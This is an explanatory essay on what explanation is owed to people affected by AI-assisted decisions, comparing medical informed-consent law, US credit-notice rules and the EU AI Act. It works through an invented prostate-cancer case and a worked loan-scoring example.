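# What explanation an AI owes the person affected by its decision

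## The question and two cases

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, which patients should see a specialist and which jobseekers an employment office will support. Some of these systems are plain scoring formulas, while others are machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. The affected person (the patient, applicant or claimant) may want to know why the decision came out as it did, or whether an AI had any part in it. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much information that person should get, and what kind.

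People in medicine have debated a similar question for decades. The law of informed consent offers three tests for what a doctor must tell a patient before treatment: what competent professionals disclose, what a reasonable person would find significant, and what this particular patient would find significant. Some writers reject all three as a model for AI because they think an explanation to each individual is the wrong thing to demand.

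### Deciding and advising

An AI system can make a decision without human judgment. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the marketing of IDx-DR, a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In a family doctor's office, the device either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months, and no clinician has to interpret the image (Cohen 2020, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*).

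Other systems only advise, but the pressure to follow their advice varies. A hospital might show its doctors an AI recommendation purely as information, or make it the default, so that a doctor who departs from it has to record the departure, consult a colleague or go before a committee. An insurer might pay only for the treatment that the AI recommended. In all these arrangements, which Cohen sketches, the doctor still nominally makes the decision.

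Human involvement makes the explanation harder to give. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a person can use a sound prediction badly or make up for a poor one, so an affected person who wants to challenge the result has to learn both what the output was and what the human did with it. They set this case aside and analyse only full automation. American credit law addresses it in *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of federal credit-notice rules. A lender that first scores an application and then has an employee review it must take its stated reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal and the employee then refused, the reasons must come from both stages. This rule works when the stages are separate, but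 it helps less when a doctor reads a recommendation and a patient's file together and forms one opinion.

The professional and the affected person also need different things from an explanation. A doctor or loan officer regularly uses the same tool and has to judge when to rely on it or overrule it. The affected person may encounter it only once and has to decide whether to accept an operation, challenge a refusal, or change something and apply again, usually without the training to interpret a technical account.

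Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, studied what people in both positions ask. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, each about one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for older people. Some participants, including jobseekers and retired people, might be assessed by such systems, while others, including job counsellors, care workers and a doctor, might use them. Participants could question the researcher freely before voting on whether to adopt the system. They asked the most questions, 187, about technical specifications, but many of these came only after the researcher gave them a prepared list of things they might ask. Another 158 questions concerned the system's context and use, such as why anyone wanted it, who was responsible for it, how it would change the conversation between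 counsellor and jobseeker, and what options there were for correction. Several participants wanted to know how the algorithm would treat their own case. Job counsellors asked most of the questions about how the system came to be built, and compared the answers with their experience of software contractors. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The sample is small and nobody in it faced an actual decision, so the study is better evidence of the range of questions people have than of what a refused applicant most wants to know.

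### Who has to explain

Current law puts the duty to explain on the decider, meaning the professional or organisation that makes a decision with or through an AI system. Under *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a person subject to a decision made with the help of certain high-risk systems can obtain an explanation from the "deployer", roughly the organisation that uses the system. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

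It is less clear how much force the article has now. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, postpones the rules that classify and regulate these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not postponed, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk.

In American consumer credit, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender may send the notice through a third party, but it escapes liability for that party's mistakes only if it supplied accurate information in time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent them. According to CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender that used AI could not excuse a missing or vague statement of reasons by pointing to the technology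 it had chosen. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, as NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) records, but the requirement of accurate reasons did not depend on it.

Medicine has also disputed who may do the explaining. In *Shinal v. Toms M.D.* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a surgeon could not delegate the duty to inform a patient, so the jury should not have considered what the surgeon's staff had told the patient. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *SB425* (2021) relaxed this rule by letting a qualified practitioner inform the patient, but the physician still owes the duty.

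A language model that drafts a refusal letter or a patient leaflet seems to fit the same pattern. It can write the explanation, but these rules do not make the model or the company that built it answerable to the affected person in place of the decider.

### Informed consent in outline

In the early 1960s, American courts began to hold doctors liable for failing to tell patients about the risks and benefits of a treatment. Patients bring few of these informed consent claims compared with ordinary malpractice suits, but Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, says the doctrine has had a far more visible effect on how doctors behave. Hall is one of the drafters of a summary of malpractice law for the American Law Institute, whose restatements courts often consult.

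Suppose a surgeon does not mention a 1% risk that an operation will leave the patient paralysed. To win a claim, the patient must establish the four things on the list Cohen uses. First, the surgeon failed to disclose a risk that the governing standard required the surgeon to disclose. Second, the risk came about. Third, the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would likely have chosen differently if told, which is the causation test. Fourth, no exception, such as an emergency, excused the failure to disclose. A patient who is not paralysed therefore has no claim, however serious the omission. The law-school slides *W6 L4 Informed Consent Causation* use the same risk to illustrate that "I could have been" paralysed is not enough.

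Most of the dispute concerns the duty to disclose. No doctor can mention everything, so the law needs a test of materiality, which is whether information matters enough to the patient's choice that the doctor must disclose it. Materiality depends on both the severity and the likelihood of a risk, so a remote chance of death may be material when a common but trivial side effect is not.

Three standards differ on whose view determines what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional-practice standard requires the doctor to disclose what a competent member of the profession would disclose in the circumstances. The reasonable-person standard requires disclosure of what a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find significant. The particular-person standard, often called the subjective standard, requires disclosure of what this individual would find significant, whether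 or not others would. US jurisdictions are split almost evenly between the professional-practice and reasonable-person standards, and Hall sees no clear trend towards either.

The doctor's duty is limited in a way that matters for any comparison with AI, because courts require only a reasonable effort to convey the information, not that the patient actually understood it. Hall defends this as a minimum standard for liability, since a court can hardly reconstruct what went on in a patient's mind. The law also requires an injury, so someone may have good reason to resent a doctor's silence and still have no grounds to sue. What an affected person is owed is therefore a wider question than when a court will award damages.

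### The prostate case

The first case comes from the opening of Cohen's article. A man with prostate cancer can have surgery to remove the prostate or choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and hold off on treatment. His doctor recommends surgery. She explains at length the steps of the operation, the benefit of eliminating the tumour, and the risks, including erectile dysfunction and incontinence. She does not tell him that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his health record.

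Cohen adds a variation in which the AI recommended one course, the doctor overruled it, and she kept quiet about that.

Both versions fit awkwardly into the claim set out above. If the operation leaves the man incontinent, he suffers a harm the doctor warned him about. She left out a fact about how she arrived at her advice, and that fact is not a risk of the procedure in the ordinary sense. Cohen therefore finds the standard cases on undisclosed risks of little use here and turns to less central ones, such as those where the surgeon was inexperienced or one surgeon replaced another. The case does involve surgery, which matters because some American states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. A patient in one of those states whose doctor used an AI to recommend a preventive drug might have no claim at all.

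### The loan case and the kinds of explanation

The second case is an invention, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A lender computes a score for each applicant:

score = 400 + 3 × income in thousands + 10 × years in current job − 40 × missed payments

The lender's AI system approves anyone who scores at least 550 and refuses everyone else, with no human review. One applicant earns 40,000 a year, has spent three years in her job and has one missed payment on file. She scores 510, which is 40 points short, and is refused. Any one of three changes would have raised her score to 550.

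| Application | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 400 + 120 + 30 − 40 | 510 |
| No missed payment | 400 + 120 + 30 − 0 | 550 |
| Seven years in the job | 400 + 120 + 70 − 40 | 550 |
| Income of 53,334 | 400 + 160.002 + 30 − 40 | 550.002 |

The lender could tell her several quite different things.

System-level information describes the AI system as a whole, including its accuracy, its training data, who approved it and whether a human supervises it. For the loan formula, it might include how often applicants with a given score default. Developers sometimes publish such facts in a model card, a short document on a model's performance and the value judgments behind its design. Huang and Grote expect experts to check this information, because judging reliability takes statistical skill that most people lack, and they hold that the public is entitled to assurance that someone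 competent has done so. This assurance can be valuable, but the applicant would not learn from it why she was refused the loan.

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to one output. The simplest version takes the contributions directly from the formula: income added 120 points, time in the job added 30, and the missed payment took away 40. The missed payment then appears to be the reason for the refusal. But an attribution needs something to compare the applicant with, and a different comparison can change the answer. One method that the CFPB accepts compares her with people who only just passed, and identifies the factors on which she falls furthest behind them. Suppose those people average an income of 45,000, five years in the job and 0.75 missed payments, for a score of 555. She trails them by 15 points on income, 20 on time in the job and 10 on missed payments,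 so the chief reason for her refusal becomes her time in the job. Both attributions are arithmetically correct. The lender need not show this working in its notice. It may name the factor without adding that her time in the job was too short or by how much.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the inputs for the output to change. The last three rows of the table are counterfactual explanations, and all of them are true at once. Many combinations of changes also qualify. For example, an income of 50,000 together with four years in the job gives exactly 550. Huang and Grote discuss this multiplicity as the "Rashomon problem". The lender can choose which true explanation to send, and the choice affects what the applicant can do next. If she learns about income or time in the job, she has a route to recourse, meaning a change in her circumstances that would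 lead to a better decision in future, though it would take a pay rise of a third or four more years with the same employer. If she learns about the missed payment and knows that she never missed one, she has grounds to contest the refusal, that is, to ask the lender to revoke or correct it.

The same kinds of information exist in principle for the man with prostate cancer. His doctor could tell him how well the system's recommendations have turned out for similar patients, that tumour size weighed most in his case, or that the system would have recommended surveillance if the tumour had been smaller. He cannot act on that last statement as a borrower might, because he cannot choose to shrink his tumour. It might still show him how close the call was, which matters to someone weighing incontinence against the worry of living with a cancer. But his doctor may not be able to supply it. Anyone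 can check an explanation of the loan formula against the formula to see whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the output. Some medical models, however, rely on relationships in the data that even their developers cannot identify, as Cohen notes.

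## The view that professional practice sets what must be explained

Under the professional-practice standard, which dominated the early years of informed consent law, a court decides whether a doctor told a patient enough by asking other doctors what they would have said. If the same standard applied to AI, an AI making a decision would have to explain whatever competent members of the relevant profession explain, even if the affected person wanted to hear something else.

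### Where the standard comes from

Irma Natanson had a breast removed in May 1955 because of cancer. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal Foundations*, her surgeon then referred her to a radiologist, John Kline, for radiation therapy. She sued over injuries from the radiation. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas held that a doctor owes a patient the disclosures "which a reasonable medical practitioner would make under the same or similar circumstances". American courts had barely begun to hold doctors liable for failing to inform patients, so the ruling enlarged doctors' duties while letting the profession define them. In a second opinion that year, reproduced in vLex's *Natanson v. Kline*, the judges responded to the claim that they had made disclosure an absolute duty and refused to rehear the case. A later ruling published by Kansas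 Courts still limits the duty in almost the same words.

The English version of this view began with a case about treatment, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient received electro-convulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time differed over those precautions. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the defendants were not liable because a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper is not negligent. In *Sidaway v Board of Governors of the Bethlem Royal Hospital* (1985), where a surgeon had not mentioned a small risk to the spinal cord, the House of Lords applied this test to what doctors tell patients. That remained the law until *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the UK Supreme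 Court ruled that the Bolam test no longer governs the advice a doctor gives, according to *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024).

The Kansas court asked what a reasonable practitioner would disclose, but under the English *Bolam* test a doctor needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion, even if many colleagues would have said more. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical and defensible basis, so a judge can reject a professional practice that lacks one.

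### The case for leaving it to professionals

Doctors have some expertise in what is useful or harmful to say. A patient who expects a bad result may do worse because of that expectation, which is called the nocebo effect. Hall says the American Law Institute's draft leaves doctors some room to avoid it. Too much detail can also make a decision harder. Berz says, for example, that a long account of an AI model's architecture or error margins may leave a patient understanding less about the choice at hand.

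The standard is also predictable. A doctor can find out beforehand what colleagues tell their patients, but cannot know what a judge will later find significant. Berz notes that rules based on custom make facts easier to establish and guard against a judge's own biases. But under such rules, a doctor who tries something better risks liability, while one who sticks to the old method is safe.

The last argument is that hindsight biases courts. By the time a court hears the case, the rare complication has happened, and it is hard to believe that anyone would have thought it too remote to mention. Hall thinks this bias is especially likely when a patient complains about a treatment never offered, since the patient knows how the chosen treatment turned out and can only imagine the alternative. A California court that Hall cites worried that a broad duty to discuss alternatives would turn routine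 decisions into a "mini-course in medical science".

Only the argument from expertise supports letting professionals in particular set the standard. A statute listing what to disclose would be as predictable and would protect doctors equally well from being judged in hindsight. Professionals' expertise also has limits. A urologist knows how often surgery for prostate cancer causes incontinence, but has no special knowledge of how much a particular man would mind it.

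### How American states divide

The near-even split among US jurisdictions has been hard to resolve. Hall and his fellow drafters first tried to write a single standard that blended the professional-practice and reasonable-person tests. The project's advisers disliked it, so the draft now sets out both tests without endorsing either. Hall reports that the states' highest courts are also split almost evenly, although some lawyers believe that modern courts favour the patient's side and legislatures the doctor's.

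The choice of standard may affect trials more than consultations. Expert witnesses matter more under the professional-practice standard because someone has to tell the jury what doctors disclose, though courts in reasonable-person states usually want experts on technical points too. Early studies found few observable differences in how doctors talked to patients under the two standards. Hall expects the standards to converge, though he admits this is partly a hope. Medical schools now teach doctors to put the patient first, and he thinks a standard based on professional opinion should follow.

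The draft also sets a minimum for the professional-practice standard. A doctor must explain the general nature and purpose of a treatment, apart from the usual exceptions such as emergencies, and must truthfully answer a patient's relevant questions, whatever other doctors do. The standard also refers to what peers regard as acceptable, so a doctor cannot rely on a common practice that the profession disapproves of.

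### McCulloch and the choice of alternatives

Professional judgment still governs part of what British doctors must discuss. Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains and saw the same cardiologist each time. She did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after his second discharge. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs as a reasonable alternative, and that a court should decide what counts as reasonable.

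In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not mention a treatment she judges unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible body of doctors would consider. If the treating doctor judges only four of them reasonable, and has that support, she need not mention the other six. She must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four, and discuss having no treatment if that is also reasonable. The cardiologist in the case had not been negligent, because an expert witness supported her view of the drugs she had not mentioned.

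The judges thought it would be odd to make doctors present options that they considered medically wrong, as the family's rule would. They thought the rule might also give patients too much information and lead doctors to list everything to protect themselves. They refused to make an exception for a doctor who knows that other responsible doctors would recommend the omitted treatment. But they also refused to let doctors shorten the list of reasonable treatments for a patient who seems uninterested, unless the patient asks to hear less. Hall's draft suggests a similar medical filter for American states that use the reasonable-person standard. Once an option passes that filter, the draft requires less than the judges did, since a doctor need only mention that the alternative exists and what it basically involves.

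A similar division of labour might suit AI. Engineers would decide which explanations of a decision are available and sound, and someone else, such as a court or regulator, would decide which of them matter. In the loan case, the engineers would reject an explanation based on the applicant's postcode, because the formula does not use postcodes. They would accept that without the missed payment she would have scored 550. They would also accept any combination of higher income and longer time in the job that adds the missing 40 points. If we count only whole years and the smallest sufficient pay rise for each, there are five such combinations, from a pay rise alone to four more years alone, so a formula with three inputs gives six sound counterfactual explanations.

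A patient can consider four treatments, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have far too many sound counterfactuals for anyone to read, so someone has to narrow them further after the engineers have finished. If the lender's own staff make that selection and call the rest unreasonable, they decide whether the applicant hears about the missed payment that she might contest. Counsel for the McCulloch family raised the same concern about medicine, arguing that a doctor's view of what is clinically suitable can contain a value judgment that the patient does not share. The court treated suitability as a matter of professional skill. That answer is more convincing for a cardiologist, who leaves out a drug because she thinks it wrong for the patient, than for a lender, who may prefer the explanation least likely to start a dispute.

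### Whether there is a practice to consult

The professional-practice standard depends on an established practice, which new technology may not have. Cohen calls this a "bootstrap problem", because nobody can say what reasonable doctors disclose about a tool they have just begun to use. He adds that a test based on what doctors already do will probably discourage them from disclosing new technology at all.

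Hall's version of the standard partly meets this objection, since doctors can have a view of what they ought to say before they have a habit of saying it. But they may disagree, and that uncertainty favours saying less. Under Bolam, a doctor who stays silent is protected as long as one responsible group of doctors approves. An American patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the governing standard, so a gap in the standard weakens the patient's case.

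Perhaps courts could look to the people who build AI systems instead. *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) asks whether the law should treat them as a profession. In most negligence cases a jury decides what reasonable care required, while in professional malpractice cases it decides only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the field. Choi would reserve this deference to custom for work that depends on subjective judgment because the field is an inexact art, carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and is essential to society.

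AI developers meet these conditions only in part. They exercise judgment mostly in the early stages, when they choose a learning algorithm, set its starting parameters and prepare the data, and even then they often reuse other people's choices. Choi accepts that some harm is unavoidable, but in 2024 he did not think AI had become essential in the way ordinary software has. He therefore favours strict liability for now, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Later, courts might defer to developers' customs where experts still have to use discretion, and apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care where experts come to agree.

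The judgment that AI is not essential may not last. Berz reports that Britain's National Health Service already uses AI to help analyse prostate scans and assess strokes. But even if AI developers had full professional status, that would not settle what to tell a patient. Choi is concerned with liability for badly built systems, and developers' customs about training data or testing give little guidance for a conversation in a clinic. Their expertise is more useful for judging whether an explanation is sound.

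### What professionals disclose now

Consent forms for clinical trials give some idea of current practice. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the forms for 114 trials involving AI on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. In 66 trials (58%), the researchers did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for. Only 34 registry entries lacked the AI method, so in at least 32 trials the researchers had described it to the registry but left it out of the form for participants. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks of any kind. Only 16 were both short and reasonably easy to read, and only one used a picture or diagram to explain what the AI did.

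These figures probably overstate somewhat how much went unexplained, because hospitals may have used different final forms and staff may have explained the AI in person. More than half of the trials were also low-risk by the researchers' own scoring. But these studies involved AI and had a written document meant to inform participants, and a doctor in an ordinary consultation may say less.

The results are a problem for the view that practice should set the standard, because if most researchers leave the AI out, a test based purely on custom would excuse the next researcher who does the same. Su and colleagues propose a checklist of 15 minimum requirements, including the AI's type, role and degree of autonomy. Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, reviewed it and rated none of the items below neutral. The checklist is only a proposal, but professional guidance can acquire legal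 weight. Berz says English judges increasingly treat clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why.

Doctors have not settled the question either. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held three online focus groups with 19 people who work at or with the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Patient advocates and ethicists tended to think that doctors should tell patients about AI, especially when it contributes to a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a message to the patient. Doctors worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own workload, and one expected to spend most of each visit explaining the tools. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also ask permission for each type of suture, or admit to looking something up in the middle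 of the night.

The suture comparison is a stronger argument against asking patients' permission to use AI than against telling them about it. As a compromise, some participants suggested telling patients about the AI without letting them opt out. The quoted remarks on disclosure all come from one group of eight people, only two of whom took part as health care providers, so they show what the disagreement is about but not how common each view is.

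Texas legislated before the profession had agreed. Ulizio and colleagues report that the state's Senate Bill 1188 now requires health care workers to disclose when they use AI to help make a diagnosis. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, asks them to tailor what they tell patients to the severity of the condition and the complexity of the decision. Berz reads English law as entitling patients to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, but not to be taught how it works.

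### The prostate case and the loan case

Under the Kansas test, the man with prostate cancer would probably have no grounds to complain that his doctor didn't tell him about the AI. Cohen thinks the AI would count under this standard as one more input to her reasoning, like a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, which doctors do not list for their patients. The same would be true if she had overruled the system. The Texas statute might not help him either, because her system recommended a treatment for a cancer that doctors had already diagnosed.

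The man's position improves if he asks whether an AI was involved. Hall's draft would require a truthful answer under either American standard, and Cohen thinks a false denial could support a claim if the man can prove the rest of his case. But a patient who doesn't suspect that an AI was involved is unlikely to ask.

McCulloch would apply if a British doctor did not mention active surveillance to him at all because the AI had ranked it low. She would need a responsible body of medical opinion that considered surveillance unreasonable for this man, and the AI's ranking would not be enough. She might struggle to find such a body, because surveillance is one of the two main approaches to the disease.

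The loan applicant gets less from this standard. It is hard to say which profession would set it, and the argument from expertise mostly does not apply, because a lender is not trying to protect her health and has no nocebo effect to worry about. A court that looked at what American lenders customarily tell applicants would find the notices that credit law already requires. A lender could follow that custom by naming her time in the job as the principal reason, without telling her about the missed payment on her file.

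## The view that a reasonable person's needs set what must be explained

Under the reasonable-person standard, professional custom no longer decides what an affected person must be told. A lender could not defend an uninformative refusal letter by showing that every other lender sends the same one. The best-known statement of the standard is *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

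### Canterbury v. Spence

Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he began to have severe pain between his shoulder blades in December 1958. After a scan of his spine showed an abnormality, a neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask for details. His mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. At the trial nine years later he still needed crutches and was incontinent.

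Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis, even without an accident such as a fall. He called this "a very slight possibility" and thought mentioning it was bad practice, because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed or upset them enough to spoil the result. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury because Canterbury had offered no medical evidence of negligence. The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that a jury could decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was serious enough to mention, without expert testimony on medical custom. The court did not find Spence at fault or decide whether the paralysis came from the surgery, the fall or the existing condition of the spine.

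The judges gave several reasons for refusing to let medical custom determine what doctors must tell patients. They doubted that doctors had a customary practice on disclosure. A court might mistake the absence of any custom for a custom of silence, and expert witnesses might present their own opinions as the view of the profession. Patients also differ too much for a general practice to justify an omission in a particular case. Courts defer to medical custom when a doctor is using medical skill, but the judges thought that deciding whether to reveal a risk often doesn't require that skill. Their most basic reason was that patients have the right to choose their treatment, and they lose part of that right if doctors control the information they need to choose.

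Professional custom still matters to some extent under the ruling. A doctor may be liable simply for leaving out what colleagues normally disclose. A doctor may also withhold a risk if sound medical judgment indicates that hearing about it would endanger the patient. But the judges refused to extend this exception to a doctor who fears only that the patient will refuse treatment, which was part of Spence's explanation for not disclosing the risk.

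Instead of relying on custom, the court defined a material risk as one that a reasonable person would probably consider significant when deciding whether to forgo the treatment. The doctor must imagine that person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know it. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people already know, such as infection. The judges conceded that it would be best for the patient to hear whatever he personally found significant, but thought this would force doctors to guess at concerns they could not know. They also judged causation by what a prudent person would have chosen.

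### Cohen's four analogies

A doctor's use of AI is not a risk of treatment in the ordinary sense, so Cohen compares it with other facts about how doctors work. Courts have required doctors to disclose some of these facts.

Cohen's comparison least favourable to disclosure, which he also makes under the professional-practice standard, treats the AI as one more input to the doctor's thinking. He finds it implausible that a court would single out the AI from the other inputs, even under the reasonable-person standard.

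A patient has a better argument if the AI resembles a substitute practitioner. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man had asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while the urologist was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that he could sue, though it classed the claims as battery and malpractice. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. Cohen would choose this analogy to argue the patient's side. The analogy is strongest when the doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically. But both cases involved someone else operating on the patient, and people may expect less exclusivity from a doctor who is only giving advice. Günther (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, suggests that a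 hidden replacement might matter even for advice, because patients usually have good reason to trust what a human expert tells them, and this trust does not simply carry over to information from a machine.

The AI may compromise the doctor's judgment, as a financial interest can. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him of a plan to develop a cell line from its cells. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests unrelated to the patient's health that may affect their judgment. An AI also influences a doctor without the patient seeing it, but Cohen points out that hospitals ideally adopt it to improve care. The analogy is closer if a hospital bought the system to save money and accepted slightly worse care.

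Cohen's last comparison is with an inexperienced doctor. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after aneurysm surgery, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable person would have considered the surgeon's limited experience material. Some medical AI is meant to let a general doctor do a specialist's work, so a patient might want to know that the doctor would be unqualified without it. On this view, the patient might also need to know whether a regulator has reviewed the system and how often it errs. But the analogy relies on a minority position, since most American courts do not require doctors to volunteer their level of experience.

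Cohen concludes that a doctor who does not mention the AI will usually not breach the law of informed consent. He finds a patient's claim more plausible in four situations: the patient asks and the doctor gives a misleading answer, the AI is opaque, the AI has an outsized role in the final decision, or the hospital uses it to cut costs. Even then, he thinks the patient would struggle to win. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, later proposed an approach based on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together.

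### Why an opaque system may be like aspirin

Suppose a doctor chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. A reasonable patient would want to know. Using an opaque AI may seem similar, because the doctor cannot explain its answers either.

Cohen replies that such a system can be more like aspirin. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they themselves don't know how it works, and nobody thinks this breaches informed consent. Unlike with the toy, they have good reason to believe that aspirin works. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug may know little about the trials behind it and rely on the regulator's judgment. Similarly, good trial results or a regulator's review could justify relying on an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. By the end of the article, Cohen therefore restates his exception for opaque systems. The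 case for disclosure is stronger when the doctor lacks good grounds to believe that the AI reaches good decisions, which may or may not be true of an opaque system.

The comparison with aspirin explains why a doctor need not describe a mechanism. It is a weaker reason for not mentioning the AI at all, since a patient who takes aspirin knows that he is taking it. The evidence must also apply to the particular patient. Cohen imagines a system that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on data from too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ. Its average accuracy would be poor evidence of how well it advised them. He sees some role for warning such patients if the system is still better than the alternative.

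### When Mello, Char and Xu would tell patients

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, start from the same legal test but are more willing to treat AI as material. They acknowledge that doctors rarely discuss older decision aids, such as software that reads heart traces. But they cite recent surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified of its use in their care. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. The researchers take this as evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it.

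They do not want doctors to mention every tool, because they consider that impractical and fear it would overwhelm patients and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Their framework asks how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient can do anything useful with the information. Mello's slides in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* break down both questions. The risk of harm depends on how dangerous the tool is, how likely an error is to reach the patient and how severe the injury could be. Patients can use the information if they can opt out or change their behaviour to protect their interests. A hospital then decides whether to ask the patient's permission, tell the patient or do neither.

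An invented example in the slides shows how the two questions can lead to different conclusions. A hospital uses an AI tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if it puts the risk at 25% or more. It sends no alert for one man, whose vital signs were already unusual, and he dies. The potential harm is death, but a patient recovering from surgery may have no practical way to opt out. He might still use the information, for instance by calling a nurse when he feels worse instead of assuming that the tool would alert one. An AI scribe that writes up a consultation will usually be less dangerous, but a patient can easily decline it, and the slides include a sample consent form for such a scribe.

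Mello would have hospitals disclose that they use a tool, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is. Hospitals would also tell patients why they believe the tool improves care, how they monitor its performance and what choice patients have. Almost all of this information is about the system as a whole, so a patient could receive all of it without learning why the tool produced his particular result.

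Hospitals partly control what patients can do with information about an AI tool. If a hospital offers no alternative to the tool, its patients can do less with the information, and the hospital has less reason to tell them. Mello and her colleagues partly address this problem by asking organisations to be open about their general use of AI and to involve patients in overseeing it, even when nobody has to tell individual patients about a tool.

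According to Stanford Health Policy (2025), their framework covers tools that humans oversee because they considered autonomous AI rare in health care. It is becoming more common. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs and doctors check its actions only at first, according to a later summary by Mello. Rose and Shapiro have proposed a rival framework that covers autonomous systems. In an article by Kusterbeck, Rose says that patients should give prior informed consent when an AI decides independently of any human, or when its suggestion would significantly change their treatment. If nothing in the patient's care changes, the hospital may not need to say anything.

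### Objections to a duty to tell

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing morally wrong if they don't tell patients they use machine learning. The article covers only systems that advise doctors and do not keep learning once in use. It predates Mello and colleagues' framework, but one of the four arguments it rejects resembles theirs. Findley and colleagues hold that information is probably material if it would change the decisions of a substantial number of patients.

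Hatherley repeats Cohen's point about other inputs in reply to Findley and colleagues, and adds three objections. First, patients' reactions cannot determine what doctors ought to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but it would be absurd to conclude that doctors must reveal their sexuality. Second, there was no evidence that people who avoid algorithms also avoid doctors who use them. Third, the known tendency to avoid algorithms even when they outperform people is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not share it.

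The example of the gay doctor is a convincing objection to a rule based purely on what patients say. The other two objections are weaker. The 60% survey figure concerns doctors who rely on AI, which is closer to the evidence Hatherley found missing, though discomfort is not the same as refusing treatment. The charge of irrationality applies only when the algorithm actually performs better, so a patient is not irrational to be wary of a system that nobody has tested at his hospital.

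Hatherley also worries that under a duty to disclose, hospitals may shift responsibility to patients by telling them about an unreliable system's risks and continuing to use it. A hospital should instead fix the system, restrict its role or stop using it. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London similarly argue that a hospital's standards for buying equipment or keeping an operating theatre sterile cannot rest on each patient's consent. This is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for safety, but it does not show that patients should hear nothing about a system that is safe enough to use.

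### When AI makes care safer

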